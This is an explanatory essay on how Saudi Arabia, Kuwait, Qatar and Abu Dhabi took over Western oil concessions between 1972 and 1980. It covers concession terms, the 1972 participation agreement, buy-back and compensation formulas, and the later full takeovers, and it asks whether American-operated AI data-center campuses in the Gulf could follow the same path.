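# The Gulf oil takeovers of the 1970s as a precedent for American-operated AI campuses

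## What were the oil concessions, and why are they compared with AI campuses?

Between 1972 and 1980, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and Abu Dhabi (the largest of the seven United Arab Emirates) took majority or full ownership of the main oil businesses that Western companies had built on their territory. American companies had built Aramco, which produced nearly all of Saudi Arabia's oil. The Saudi state bought its first shares in Aramco, a 25 percent stake, in 1973. According to Aramco's *Our history*, the state's stake rose to 60 percent in 1974 and 100 percent in 1980. In most of these takeovers, the government negotiated the terms, acquired ownership in stages and paid the companies.

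American companies now help build and run very large data centers for artificial intelligence in some of the same states. The hosts might one day take over these sites gradually, as they did with oil, once they can run them without help. The oil companies held an unusual kind of contract, and its terms help in judging whether this could happen.

### What a concession gave each side

A concession gave one foreign company the exclusive right to find, produce and sell a country's oil, usually over a huge area and for decades. Standard Oil Company of California (Socal) won the Saudi concession in May 1933. Its text is in a British government file, Qatar Digital Library's *Coll 6/48 'Oil: Concessions in Saudi Arabia'*. The concession gave Socal the sole right to explore for, drill, refine, transport and export oil throughout eastern Saudi Arabia for sixty years. In return, Socal owed a first payment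 of £30,000 in gold, rent of £5,000 a year until it found oil, and then a royalty of four gold shillings on each ton produced, whatever the oil sold for. *King 'Abd al-'Aziz' Negotiations with Concessionaire Oil Companies in Saudi Arabia* (Bin Salman, 2002) puts the royalty at about 22 cents a barrel.

The concession's less famous clauses put the company in charge of operations. In the Qatar Digital Library's copy, the enterprise was to be "directed and supervised by Americans", who would hire Saudis as far as practicable, and the company could end the agreement on thirty days' notice. It paid no taxes and could build whatever roads, ports and camps it thought necessary (Articles 21 and 22). The government could send inspectors and check how much oil was produced (Article 16), but this did not give it the power to set the amount. In the talks, King Abdulaziz had asked for minimum royalties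 of 200,000 gold pounds a year, which Bin Salman, a Saudi prince who was deputy oil minister when he wrote, explains as a way to force the company to produce in volume. The king settled for £100,000, payable once Socal found oil in commercial quantities, as an advance that the company could recover from later royalties.

Kuwait's grant of December 1934 was even broader, covering the entire state, including its islands and territorial waters, for 75 years. The text in Qatar Digital Library's *Coll 30/91(2) 'Koweit Oil Concession'* gives the Kuwait Oil Company outright ownership of all the oil it produced and the right to sell it at home or abroad. The company's duties were mostly to drill, with 4,000 feet required within four years and 30,000 within twenty. One version of the agreement, in Qatar Digital Library's negotiating file *Coll 30/91(1) 'Koweit Oil Concession'*, barred the ruler from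 annulling it by legislation or by "any other act whatever", except on grounds listed in the agreement. Kuwait's rulers later asked for a Kuwaiti on the board, but the owners refused, according to Country Studies' *Oil Industry*. According to a document in the Arabian Gulf Digital Archive, the Abu Dhabi concession also covered the ruler's whole territory, for 100,000 rupees a year until the company found oil.

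The companies decided how much oil to pump and what price to put on it. Hickel writes in *The Role of Expropriation in the Formation of the OPEC Cartel* that they made both decisions unilaterally, and that host governments set only the tax rate, and sometimes not even that. The original Saudi contract would have lasted until 1993 and the Kuwaiti one until 2009.

### Who owned the companies in 1970

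Socal sold half of its Saudi venture to Texaco in 1936. Ten years later, the two sold stakes to the companies that became Exxon and Mobil, which had the money and sales networks to move far more oil. All four were American, at the king's insistence. The Saudi state had no stake then, and MEED's *Saudi Aramco* dates the state's first shares to 1973.

In Kuwait, British Petroleum (BP) and the American company Gulf Oil were equal partners. Their company produced 940 million of Kuwait's 1,012 million barrels of oil in 1969, according to *The Oil of Kuwait* (1970), published by Kuwait's Ministry of Finance and Oil. The main onshore concessions in Abu Dhabi and Qatar belonged to sister companies of the Iraq Petroleum Company, a mostly European consortium with the same shareholders. *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, a chapter of a US Senate report, lists each shareholder's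 stake.

| Concession | Owners in 1970 | American share |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia (Aramco) | Socal 30%, Texaco 30%, Exxon 30%, Mobil 10% | 100% |
| Kuwait (Kuwait Oil Company) | BP 50%, Gulf 50% | 50% |
| Abu Dhabi and Qatar, onshore | BP, Shell and the French company CFP 23.75% each; Exxon and Mobil 23.75% together; Gulbenkian interests 5% | 23.75% |

The claim that American companies built and ran the Gulf's oil industry is therefore exactly right only for Saudi Arabia. American companies were junior partners in Abu Dhabi, now the site of one of the largest planned AI campuses.

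### Royalties, posted prices and the 50/50 split

A flat royalty suits a host country that does not know whether it has any oil, but much less so once the oil is flowing. According to Bin Salman's figures for 1949, the posted price, which was the official price per barrel that the companies published, was $1.80, and production cost Aramco no more than 20 cents. The state's royalty had by then risen to 33 cents, which left the company $1.27.

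The Saudis had already been getting better terms for each new grant. After the discovery of 1938, they granted more land in return for raising the yearly rent from £5,000 to £20,000. In 1948 they got 27 cents a barrel on offshore oil, when the onshore rate was about 22 cents. In 1949 Paul Getty, an independent oilman, agreed to pay 55 cents a barrel and a quarter of net profits for the Saudi half of a zone shared with Kuwait. Venezuela had been taking half of the oil companies' profits since 1943, and one of the companies paying it was a part-owner of Aramco.

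In November 1950 the king decreed an income tax that would take half of Aramco's profits. This flatly contradicted the tax exemption in the 1933 contract, and for two months Aramco's executive vice president, Fred Davies, said so. The Saudi finance minister replied that even rich countries have to raise taxes now and then. TIME, reporting on the deal as it was signed, thought Aramco had little choice. The two sides agreed on an even split on December 30, with the royalty counting toward the state's half and serving as a minimum. Per barrel, the rule was roughly:

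state's income = ½ × (price − cost)

At the 1949 posted price, this gives ½ × ($1.80 − $0.20), or 80 cents a barrel, compared with 33 cents before. The real gain was smaller because Aramco's reported profit was only about 90 cents a barrel. TIME expected the state to receive $90 million for 1950 instead of $60 million; Bin Salman puts the final figure at about $112 million.

Aramco also got a written promise from the finance minister that he would demand no more than half. The company had invested $400 million in the country and remembered Mexico's expropriation of American oil firms in 1938, so it preferred a generous deal to a long dispute. I would not read too much goodwill into this on either side, but the sequence matters for what came later. A host overrode a signed contract by its own law, the company protested, and they settled and kept working together. Other Gulf states soon wanted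 the same. Qatar's ruler held out for terms like those of Iraq and Kuwait, while the company there argued that an even split did not pay early in an oilfield's life, according to correspondence in the Arabian Gulf Digital Archive's *Agreement between Ruler of Qatar and Petroleum Development (Qatar) Limited*.

Under the new system, the host states taxed profits calculated from the posted price, so a company that lowered the posted price also lowered their income. In the summer of 1960 Exxon cut it by 14 cents a barrel without asking the Saudis. The state bore half of the cut, 7 cents a barrel, and Hickel puts the Saudi shortfall at $30 million. That September the main exporters founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC). A U.S. State Department document lists its first demands as stable prices, a return to the earlier posted levels, and consultation before any further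 change, but not yet ownership.

### From a share of profits to a share of the company

At a conference in Vienna on June 24 and 25, 1968, OPEC adopted a declaration of policy, published as *Guidelines for Petroleum Policy in O.P.E.C. Member Countries* (1969). The declaration stated that members should develop their own oil directly where they could, and that governments should take over setting posted prices from the companies. Companies should also hand back parts of their concession areas on a faster schedule. Where an existing contract gave the state no share in the company holding the concession, the government could acquire "a reasonable participation" on "the principle of changing circumstances".

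Two arguments supported this. The first was the United Nations principle that every country has permanent sovereignty over its natural resources, which *The Role of OPEC in the 21st Century* (2000) describes, in the declaration's terms, as an inalienable right. The second was that circumstances had changed. A ruler who signed in 1933 was poor, had no proven oil and knew little about the business. None of that was true by 1968, so, the argument went, the old bargain no longer fully bound his successors. Hickel objects that this let governments rewrite a contract whenever they judged that circumstances warranted it, which is a fair reading and more or less describes what had happened in 1950.

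The idea of a state shareholding was older than OPEC. The first Saudi concession, which King Abdulaziz granted to a British syndicate in the 1920s and later withdrew, gave the state the right to buy 20 percent of any company formed to work the concession and to name one of six directors. The 1968 claim was new because it applied to contracts that had never offered a share. The companies rejected it and kept control of price and output for the time being.

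In what OPEC called participation, the host state buys, by agreement, part of the company or of the assets that work the concession. In a nationalization, the state takes ownership by its own legal act, with or without payment. When Kuwait nationalized Aminoil, a smaller American producer, in 1977, it paid compensation based on its own valuation, according to Country Studies. At the end of 1972, Resources for the Future, an American research institute, reported that Iraq was leaning toward paying lower compensation than its neighbors. The Saudi newspaper Arab News therefore draws the contrast too sharply when it says that Saudi Arabia purchased American assets while Libya, Iraq and Iran simply confiscated them without compensation.

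The companies did not always agree freely. The four Gulf states reached a general participation agreement with them in 1972, but only after King Faisal of Saudi Arabia had hinted at what he might do if the companies refused. Hickel quotes an American executive who told the Saudi oil minister, "No matter how you slice it, it's still nationalization." The executive was right about the pressure, but the method still made a practical difference, because a negotiated sale left the companies with a price they had accepted and a reason to stay.

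A state could also own its oil without controlling production. Iran had nationalized its oil in the early 1950s, yet in 1972 a consortium of Western companies was still managing production there, as Resources for the Future noted. It is similarly hard to say who "has" an AI campus, which involves more parts that can be owned or controlled separately.

### What an AI campus consists of

An AI campus is a large site of data centers with its own power supply, built to train AI models or run them for users. It needs land and electricity in quantities that few places can spare. Its buildings contain cooling equipment, cabling and AI chips, which are specialized processors, such as Nvidia's, that do the models' calculations. The calculating capacity these chips provide is called compute. Operating staff keep the machines running, replace what fails and control who can log in. The models are software,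 which a developer can load onto the chips or remove from them. The customers may be on another continent.

Different parties can control different parts of an AI campus. A local company can own the land and buildings, an American cloud company can run the machines, and an AI developer can rent them by the year. Each party can stop the work in a different way. The host can cut the power, the operator can lock people out, customers can send their jobs elsewhere, and the US government can refuse the export license for the next shipment of chips. When the US government approved advanced Nvidia chips for the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain in late 2025, it attached strict security and reporting requirements, according to *If Compute is the New Oil* (2026), an essay by Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.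 The essay also describes Emirati and Saudi proposals for "digital embassies", which would let a foreign government or firm keep data and systems in the Gulf under its own country's law.

An oil concession gave one company control of exploration, drilling, pipelines and export under a single contract. A state that bought the company therefore took over the whole operation, at least up to the point where the oil was loaded for export. On an AI campus, a host state could buy the buildings and still have very little control over the chips or the models.

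### The comparison in its simplest form

Yacoubian and Zabin argue that compute is like oil. Both need enormous upfront investment, which ties companies and host countries together for years. Both are exposed to export controls, political pressure and sabotage, and both have military and civilian uses. The Gulf has cheap energy, capital and permissive rules, while the United States has the best chips, so each side needs the other.

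They also name the analogy's main weakness, that compute has no "single geographic capture point". Oil sits under one country's soil, but compute depends on chips, software, energy and data centers, and controlling one of these doesn't give a country control of the rest. They think this rules out an oil-style embargo but leaves room for more limited pressure.

They conclude that the two sides will depend on each other more, and they do not predict that Gulf states will take over American-run sites. Predicting a takeover requires the further assumption that AI campuses will follow the pattern of Aramco and its neighbors, in which foreigners arrived with money and skills the host lacked, the host grew richer and learned the business, and it eventually asked to own what it used to license out.

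## How did the 1972 participation agreement work?

The 1972 General Agreement on Participation gave Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and Abu Dhabi a quarter of the main oil concessions on their territory from January 1, 1973, with the right to buy more, up to 51 percent by 1982. It also set what they would pay, who would manage the fields and who would sell the oil. Within months the four states were asking for better terms, and the schedule was never completed. Even so, the agreement is the closest thing in this history to a written plan for a gradual takeover.

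### Yamani's case for a share

The plan was mainly the work of Ahmed Zaki Yamani, the Saudi oil minister. At an Arab petroleum congress in March 1967, supporters of nationalization attacked the Saudi and Kuwaiti governments for opposing it, and spoke of company bribes and the CIA. Stevens writes in *Joint Ventures in Middle East Oil 1957*, a University of London thesis completed in April 1974 when the agreement was already breaking down, that the two governments had no alternative to propose. A month after the congress, Yamani suggested "some sort of partnership" with the companies. By June 1968 he was asking for a half share, with control of all oil operations to follow in ten to twenty-five years.

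Iran's experience had made nationalization look dangerous. After Iran seized its oil industry in 1951, the big companies kept nearly all of its oil off the market, and its oil revenue fell almost to nothing. But Yamani's main argument, set out in a paper in spring 1969, was about prices. The big companies made most of their profit from producing crude oil, and OPEC no longer let them cut the posted price, on which they paid tax. Any further discount to customers therefore came out of their own profits, so they had good reason to hold the market price up. If the host states took the oilfields, the companies would become customers and want the cheapest oil they could get. The states, with more oil than they could sell, would then undercut one another until the price collapsed. A state that bought only a share would keep the companies on the sellers' side while it learned the business.

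Yamani thought participation would work only if the states also got a share of the companies' refining and sales business. Otherwise they would have to sell their new oil on the open market, which would push the price down. By the time talks began in 1972, the states had almost dropped this demand. Oil consumption had jumped in 1969 and 1970 and prices were climbing, so selling on the open market looked less risky. Stevens notes that as the talks went on, the host states spoke less about partnership and experience and more about revenue.

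In September 1972, A. J. Meyer of Harvard University told a Washington conference that many Arab, Iranian and Western experts still feared wholesale nationalization. They expected it to make prices unstable and perhaps to cut the producing governments' income per barrel sharply. His speech is in the Middle East Institute's *World Energy Demands and the Middle East* (1972).

### From refusal to signature

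In July 1971 OPEC called on its members to take immediate steps toward participation. The companies did not want to discuss it. According to Aramco's own history, *Energy to the World* (McMurray, 2024), Frank Jungers, who negotiated for Aramco and later ran it, suggested giving the Saudi government half the profits from any new fields instead of a stake in the whole company. That would have left the owners with everything already in production.

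When talks opened in early 1972, the companies called the demand for a share confiscatory and unacceptable as a basis for discussion, according to GAO's *Issues Related To Foreign Sources Of Oil For The United States* (1974), a report by the US Congress's auditors. OPEC's side replied that the governments would legislate if the companies refused to negotiate. The companies then offered a partnership in areas with undeveloped oil, similar to Jungers's idea, and the host governments rejected it.

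One American executive had told Yamani that his colleagues would never accept any government as a partner, even their own. King Faisal then wrote to the companies himself, saying that he expected them to cooperate and that "they should not oblige us to take measures" to put participation into effect. Hickel treats this letter as the moment the companies gave in, because a conservative king was hinting at expropriation.

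On March 10, 1972, Aramco's owners accepted a 20 percent state share in principle. Within ten days the companies had told Kuwait, Qatar, Abu Dhabi and Iraq the same. Article 32 of the 1933 Saudi concession had already given Saudis the right to buy 20 percent of any stock the company issued to the public, but the company stayed private and never issued any.

The companies had still conceded nothing on price, timing or the division of the oil, and negotiating these terms took seven more months. Between 100 and 150 lawyers, accountants and oil experts followed Yamani from hotel to hotel, and the longest session was at a mountain resort in Lebanon. Aramco's lawyers wrote the first draft to get ahead of the other companies, and McMurray says the final agreement was developed from that draft. This may help explain why the text protects the companies' existing rights so carefully.

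By the end of May, the companies were still resisting OPEC's demands for an eventual 51 percent stake and immediate possession of oil in proportion to each state's share. In June, OPEC's members threatened "definite concerted action" if the talks failed. Its secretary general said that this would mean wholesale nationalization, and that few countries would then be satisfied with 20 percent. The threat was credible because Iraq had just nationalized its main concession.

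The two sides initialed a text in New York on October 5. According to GAO, the only surprise was that the initial share had risen from 20 to 25 percent, apparently in the final talks. Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi signed in Riyadh on December 20, Qatar on January 4, 1973, and Kuwait on January 8. Yamani had also been negotiating for Iraq, which never signed. Because the General Agreement was only a framework, each state then had to work out the details with its own companies.

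### The schedule, and who kept control

The states' share was to stay at 25 percent for five years. They could then buy another 5 percent each January from 1978 to 1981 and a final 6 percent in January 1982, which would bring their share to 51 percent. These were the earliest dates a state could buy, and no state had to.

The final date was January 1, 1982, though accounts of the agreement differ. Stevens takes this date from the schedule annexed to the agreement, and Tamboezer (1974), in *Government Revenues per Barrel in the OPEC-Countries 1957*, a Dutch study of oil taxation, lists the same steps. In New Zealand, The Press' *Gulf oil pact* (1972) gave the date as 1985 a few days after the settlement, and explained that the slow rise would give the hosts time to acquire the technical knowledge they would need. Three weeks later, The Press' *Gulf oil accord* (1972) gave 1983, as do GAO's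 report and the analysis by Resources for the Future. Irwin wrote that October, in *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Irwin to President Nixon*, that the negotiators had not yet settled the date. The 1983 date probably survived from early press reports.

A quarter share gave the state a part in management but not the final say. Article 6 gave each state the right "to take an active part" in running its concession, but major decisions needed the approval of a certain number of partners. Each country was to settle that number later with its companies. Major decisions covered most of what an oil company has to decide, including budgets, exploration and development plans, sales of assets, the choice of key staff, and pay.

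Resources for the Future assumed that the companies would control decisions until the state's share reached 51 percent, and expected considerable friction as that point approached. Stevens was not sure that even 51 percent would give the state control. In every existing joint venture with an uneven split, the smaller partner had a veto, and a partner that understood the technology could have considerable control whatever its share.

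Article 9 of the agreement also confirmed that the concessions remained in full force, and neither side could change their terms without the other's consent. The companies had reason to want this in writing after OPEC's 1968 declaration on changing circumstances.

Under the agreement, a state would by default own its percentage of the assets directly and take its percentage of the oil, though it could choose to hold shares in the operating company instead. When the Saudi state took its share, the stakes of Exxon, Texaco and Socal fell to 22.5 percent each, and Mobil's fell to 7.5 percent.

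### Who sold the state's oil

Each state's quarter share of the concession entitled it to a quarter of the oil, known as participation crude. The four states had little or no refining or marketing business of their own to handle this oil, and the companies had already promised much of it to customers. The companies therefore agreed to buy most of it back, in two categories.

Bridging crude was oil that the companies needed to meet their existing commitments. They could claim up to 75 percent of the state's share in the first year, and less each year until the right expired after the third year. Phase-in crude was oil that the state could not yet sell. At the state's request, the companies had to take up to 15 percent of its share in the first year and up to 70 percent in the fourth. The limit then fell to 10 percent by the tenth year. The states asked for the maximum in each of the first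 four years, which divided their oil as follows.

| Year | Bridging crude | Phase-in crude | State's own sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| 1974 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1975 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 1976 | none | 70% | 30% |

In 1973, a state that owned 25 percent of the oil had to find buyers for only 2.5 percent of total output. In Saudi Arabia, that was still 175,000 barrels a day if Aramco produced 7 million. Stevens calculated that the amount would approach a million barrels a day by 1976 if output grew by 20 percent a year.

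Tamboezer sets out the formulas for the buy-back prices. Both started from the tax-paid cost, which was the company's cost of producing a barrel of its own, including tax and royalty. The price of bridging crude was the tax-paid cost, plus a quarter of the difference between that cost and the posted price, plus a fixed sum. The price of phase-in crude was the tax-paid cost plus a different fixed sum. For Arabian Light, one of the Saudi grades, the formulas gave about $2.05 a barrel for bridging crude and $1.97 for phase-in crude in January 1973. Stevens thought the negotiators were aiming for roughly the market price for bridging crude and a little less for phase-in crude.

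The fixed sums work out to about 19 and 35 cents. Applying the same sums to the higher posted price of August 1973 gives $2.39 and $2.26, the buy-back prices the two sides adopted that month. So the formulas raised the buy-back price along with the posted price, but did not keep it level with the open-market price, which was soon much higher.

Kuwait agreed to special terms because its government had capped output at 3 million barrels a day, so BP and Gulf could not pump more to replace the oil they were losing. Kuwait guaranteed to sell them back most of the state's quarter of the oil for three years, in return for slightly higher prices.

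The agreement also set rules for later years, when the two sides might want different amounts of oil. Each declared its needs three years ahead. One partner could take more than its percentage if the other took less, and a partner that wanted more capacity than the other could get it by paying a special price for the extra oil. Stevens found these provisions obscure and thought the whole agreement too rigid for such a fast-changing market.

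### What the states paid

The two sides argued most about compensation. The hosts wanted to pay net book value, which is what the wells, pipelines and plant had cost, less the depreciation already charged. Much of this equipment was old and the companies had written off much of its cost, so the bill would have been small. The companies wanted a price based on the profits they expected from the oil still underground. They compromised on "updated" book value, which counted past spending on production facilities and exploration and raised it for inflation.

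Tamboezer's summary of the formula shows why the updated value came out well above net book value. For each past year, the calculation took what the company had spent, subtracted only the tax it had saved through depreciation, and multiplied the remainder by an index of Middle East construction prices. Suppose a company spent $100 on a pipeline in 1957 and had written it off completely by 1972, so its net book value was zero. At a tax rate of 50 percent, depreciation had saved the company only $50 in tax, leaving $50 to count. The index rose from 100 to 172 over those years, so the updated value was $86, and a quarter of it cost $21.50.

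The choice of index also mattered. A United Nations index of prices for exported manufactured goods had risen only to 138 over the same period. Stevens mentions a study's claim that the agreement's index exaggerated inflation, and adds that nobody had published the details of how the negotiators calculated it.

The states paid nothing for the oil still in the ground, even though they acquired a share of the concession rights as well as the equipment. The oil already belonged to the state under the principle of permanent sovereignty, which OPEC had invoked in 1968. Leaving it out of the price also made practical sense because, as Stevens points out, a state that paid the full present value of the companies' future profits would have gained nothing by buying in.

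A sale in Abu Dhabi gives some idea of how much the oil was worth. Johns (1973), in the Financial Times report *Abu Dhabi to pay*, put the cost of the state's 25 percent of the main offshore company at about $80 million. Meanwhile a Japanese group was paying BP $780 million for a stake in the same company that works out at 30 percent. The Japanese were paying about eight times as much per percentage point as the government, and most of the difference was presumably the value of the oil. Abu Dhabi's oil minister, Mani al-Oteiba, had already claimed part of the $780 million for the state.

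These were the bills for the first 25 percent:

| State | Payment | Per barrel of daily capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | about $500 million | $351 |
| Abu Dhabi | $152 million | about $545 |
| Kuwait | $150 million | $200 |
| Qatar | about $71 million | $592 |

The capacity figures come from Stevens, who gave $580 for Abu Dhabi based on an October 1972 estimate of $162 million. The table adjusts his figure to reflect the sum that Oteiba announced in January 1973.

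Kuwait's bill was low for the amount of oil it produced. The Kuwait Oil Company produced nearly 150 million tons in 1972, while Abu Dhabi's two main companies together produced 50 million. Johns explains that the Kuwaiti fields had mostly needed less investment for their output, and that the companies had invested much earlier. Even after the adjustment for inflation, Kuwait paid $1 for each ton of yearly production and Abu Dhabi about $3. Basing the price on past spending therefore favored the hosts with the best fields. A price based on expected profits would have tended to charge those hosts more per ton, because oil that is cheap to produce is more profitable.

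A state could pay at once or in three yearly installments of 30, 35 and 35 percent, with interest on the balance at one percentage point above the London interbank rate for dollars.

### What a share was worth per barrel

The agreement's effect on a government's income is easiest to follow on a single barrel. For Arabian Light on January 1, 1973, Tamboezer gives a posted price P of $2.591, a royalty rate r of 12.5 percent, a tax rate t of 55 percent and a production cost c of 11 cents. On a barrel that belonged to the company, the state collected the royalty, and then tax on what remained after royalty and cost:

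rP + t(P − rP − c) = 0.324 + 0.55 × (2.591 − 0.324 − 0.11) = $1.51

On a barrel of its own, the state received the selling price B and bore the cost of production:

B − c = 2.05 − 0.11 = $1.94

The $2.05 is the average price of all the state's oil in 1973, with 75 percent at the bridging price, 15 percent at the phase-in price and 10 percent at the $2.15 that Tamboezer assumes for the state's own sales. If the state's share is s, its average income per barrel is (1 − s) × 1.51 + s × 1.94.

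| State's share | Average income per barrel | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.51 | none |
| 25% | $1.62 | 11 cents |
| 51% | $1.73 | 22 cents |

Tamboezer's own figure for 25 percent is a little higher, at $1.645, because he does not deduct the cost of producing the state's barrels. The agreement made each state bear its share of the costs, so $1.62 is the better figure. The last row assumes prices and the mix of sales stay as they were in 1973, which is useful for comparison but was never likely.

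These are modest gains for such a large change in ownership, because the state was already taking most of the money. If the market price was $2.15, a barrel earned $2.04 after costs, and the state already received 74 percent of that in tax and royalty. A 51 percent share would have raised this to 85 percent. Raising the posted price increased the state's income faster. Between January and August 1973, the posted price of Arabian Light rose to $3.066, largely to make up for the falling dollar. This added 29 cents to the state's income on every company barrel, more than it would have gained from owning 51 percent of the concession at January's prices.

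The share was nevertheless cheap. Saudi Arabia exported about 2.2 billion barrels in 1972. At that volume, a 25 percent share would bring in about $235 million more a year, enough to cover the $500 million bill in a little over two years. The original concession had another twenty years to run. Oteiba expected Abu Dhabi to receive $226 million in extra income over three years, against its bill of $152 million, from which Johns also concluded that the share would pay for itself in about two years.

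GAO concluded that the hosts could meet the payments from the added revenue and so acquire control without spending their own money. That is slightly too optimistic, because each state also had to pay its share of any new investment. Aramco's capital spending was then rising from about $40 million a year to $450 million, and would later reach roughly $5 billion. Saudi Arabia's quarter of $450 million was more than $110 million, or nearly half of its yearly gain, though the spending also paid for more oil to sell.

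### What each side thought it had gained

Kuwait's oil minister, A. R. Atiqi, defended the agreement by saying its basic aim was control, not money. The per-barrel figures partly support him, since the host governments could have raised as much through the posted price. But a 25 percent stake did not yet give them much control. The agreement gave them a part in decisions the companies used to make alone, their own oil to sell while they learned the business of selling it, and an option to acquire a majority stake on a fixed schedule. Yamani could also tell supporters of nationalization that he had got a share of the fields without risking a boycott or a price war.

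The companies thought they had gained time and a secure supply. Irwin told Nixon that the compensation, "although not generous, is not confiscatory", and that the companies could count on relatively stable access to oil at reasonable prices. They would go on marketing most of the oil for years, and he expected consumers to pay slightly higher prices as a result. Exxon's chairman spoke of a "more stable future". Tamboezer quotes the phrase with some irony, because companies had hoped for the same from a five-year price agreement in 1971 and had been disappointed within months.

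This stability depended on other producers accepting the terms. Libya called the agreement a step forward but said it was not bound by it, and both Libya and Iraq insisted on paying no more than net book value. Yamani made things harder by boasting that his agreement was four times "better" than the one the Shah of Iran had reached with the companies that spring, according to *Iranian Oil Negotiations*, a State Department note by the Bureau of Intelligence and Research. Iran promptly demanded a revision of its own agreement.

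## How did 25 percent become full ownership?

The 1972 agreement let the host states reach 51 percent in 1982 at the earliest, but Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Qatar held 60 percent by the end of 1974. Kuwait bought the rest of its main oil company in December 1975, and Saudi Arabia completed its purchase of Aramco in 1980.

The schedule broke down partly because Iraq and Libya had seized larger shares than Yamani had negotiated. Then, in late 1973, oil prices rose so steeply that even with a 25 percent government share, the companies kept profits that the host governments found hard to defend at home.

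### What Iraq and Libya took

Iraq's dispute with the Iraq Petroleum Company was much older than the participation talks. In 1961 Iraq took back the undeveloped 99.5 percent of the concession area, according to al-Chalaby (2008). The company kept the fields it was already working. In early 1972 it cut output in the north because oil shipped from the Mediterranean had become more expensive than oil shipped from the Gulf, according to the CIA intelligence memorandum *Iraq*. Iraq had watched its neighbors expand and wanted the output restored. After months of failed talks, it nationalized the northern fields on June 1, 1972.

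Iraq's seizure of IPC was expensive at first, and the country's oil output and exports fell by nearly 15 percent that year. Katz, in *Iraqi Nationalization of IPC*, a State Department memorandum written within days of the seizure, estimated that Iraq could lose $40 million for every month it failed to sell the oil. He recommended that Washington support a boycott, because the companies needed to show that nationalization did not work. He also expected the seizure to harden Yamani's position, since Yamani could not let himself be "completely outflanked by the radicals".

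Iraq and the oil companies settled on February 28, 1973. Iraq agreed to hand over oil worth about $300 million as compensation for the northern fields and the land it had taken in 1961, and to repay about $70 million in loans. The companies owed Iraq more than $360 million in back taxes, so the sums almost canceled out. The companies would also get some cheap oil through their French partner, CFP, but most of the nationalized oil stayed under Iraqi control. Eliot, in *Settlement to Iraqi Oil Dispute*, told the White House that Yamani and the Shah of Iran had regarded Iraq as the test of whether the companies treated their friends better than their enemies. Saudi Arabia had just agreed to pay about $500 million for a quarter of Aramco, and Eliot thought the companies would have to explain the Iraqi terms.

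Libya acted for political reasons as well as commercial ones. It nationalized BP's operations on December 7, 1971, a week after Britain had failed to stop Iran from occupying three islands in the Gulf. In June 1973 it took over the business of Nelson Bunker Hunt, an American independent, in retaliation for US support of Israel. Occidental, another American company, accepted a 51 percent state share in August, and on September 1 Libya announced it was taking 51 percent of nine companies. The following February it took the other 49 percent from three of them, including subsidiaries of Texaco and Socal, two of Aramco's part-owners. Libya promised compensation for the February seizures, but *The Changing Attitudes in the World Oil Community* (Ghobashy, 1974), a survey from that spring, found that no details had followed.

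Libya had reached 51 percent ownership more than eight years before the Gulf states could. According to Aramco's company history, the more radical Arab governments had begun to scoff at Yamani's 25 percent. Yamani had warned the companies that Saudi Arabia could not by itself resist the trend toward nationalization, and that they should come to terms and save what they could.

### What the price rise did to the agreement

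On October 16, 1973, ten days into a new Arab-Israeli war, the Gulf producers raised the posted price by 70 percent, to $5.11, without the companies' consent. By January 1, 1974, the posted price of Arabian Light was $11.65, four and a half times what it had been a year earlier.

The 1972 agreement had assumed fairly stable prices. At $11.65, with royalty still at 12.5 percent, tax at 55 percent and production costs at 11 cents, the state's income on a barrel that belonged to the company was:

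0.125 × 11.65 + 0.55 × (11.65 − 1.46 − 0.11) = $7.00

The state made much more on a barrel it owned than on one it taxed. Ghobashy writes that Saudi Arabia was selling its participation crude back to Aramco's owners at 93 percent of the posted price, or $10.83. After costs, that left $10.72. The state now gained $3.72 by owning a barrel instead of taxing it, up from 43 cents in January 1973. If the companies could sell their own oil at the same price, they also made $3.72 on every barrel they still owned, an increase they had done nothing to earn.

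The governments claimed this money both by owning more of the oil and by taxing the companies' oil more heavily. In November 1974 three Gulf states met in Abu Dhabi and raised the royalty to 20 percent and the tax to 85 percent. The other Gulf members of OPEC adopted these rates in December.

| State's income per barrel | January 1973 | Early 1974 | With the rates of November 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
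| On a company barrel | $1.51 | $7.00 | $10.16 |
| On a state barrel | $1.94 | $10.72 | $10.72 |
| Gain from ownership | $0.43 | $3.72 | $0.56 |

The last column holds prices at early 1974 levels, so it is only a rough guide, but it helps explain the timing of the takeovers. A larger share was worth a great deal of money then. A year later the state was already collecting nearly all the profit through taxes, so the companies had much less to lose by selling the rest. *Aminoil Revisited* (Hunter and Sinclair, 2005), a legal study, quotes a later tribunal's finding that the new rates left companies about 22 cents a barrel and effectively turned their concessions into service contracts.

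### Kuwait's parliament and the 60 percent agreement

Kuwait's elected National Assembly had to ratify the 1972 agreement, but the 25 percent share took effect in January 1973 while the Assembly was still considering the agreement. Assembly members and the Kuwait Trade Union Federation objected, according to the summary of a British diplomatic file in the Arabian Gulf Digital Archive, *Oil affairs in Kuwait* (1973).

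Much of the opposition concerned how fast the companies were pumping oil. *Our Story*, the state-owned Kuwait Petroleum Corporation's own account, explains that Assembly members disliked seeing Kuwait's oil so quickly exchanged for dollars that were losing value. They suspected BP and Gulf of extracting as much as possible before a nationalization. Output averaged about 3.3 million barrels a day, and the Assembly told the company to limit it. The British files also mention an incorrect estimate of Kuwait's reserves, and the question of whether the company had misled the oil minister, Atiqi, about it or he had misled the Assembly. Members who doubted the company's figures had little reason to accept a ten-year wait for control.

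During 1973 the discussion moved to 51 percent and then to the possibility of 100. A draft law would have nationalized every oil company in the country. The British ambassador, A. J. Wilton, recommended that BP and Gulf give Kuwait what it wanted, according to another file summary from the Arabian Gulf Digital Archive. The companies were unwilling, and had trouble finding out exactly what the Kuwaitis were asking for.

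In December 1973, with oil prices soaring, Kuwait announced that it would take 60 percent. The companies agreed on January 29, 1974, for $112 million, and the two sides were to review their relationship before the end of 1979. Some members of the Assembly still wanted more. Its economic and financial committee recommended rejecting the agreement and sending the government back to negotiate, according to the archive's *Oil affairs in Kuwait* (1974). The Assembly eventually ratified the agreement that year.

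On June 4, 1974, the Assembly held a confidence vote on Atiqi over his dealings with the companies, the high level of exports and the number of Kuwaitis working in the industry. An online record of the vote, *طرح الثقة بالعتيقي 1974*, lists 19 members against him, one for him and 13 abstentions, with many absent. He stayed in office, but any future minister could see the risk of settling for too little.

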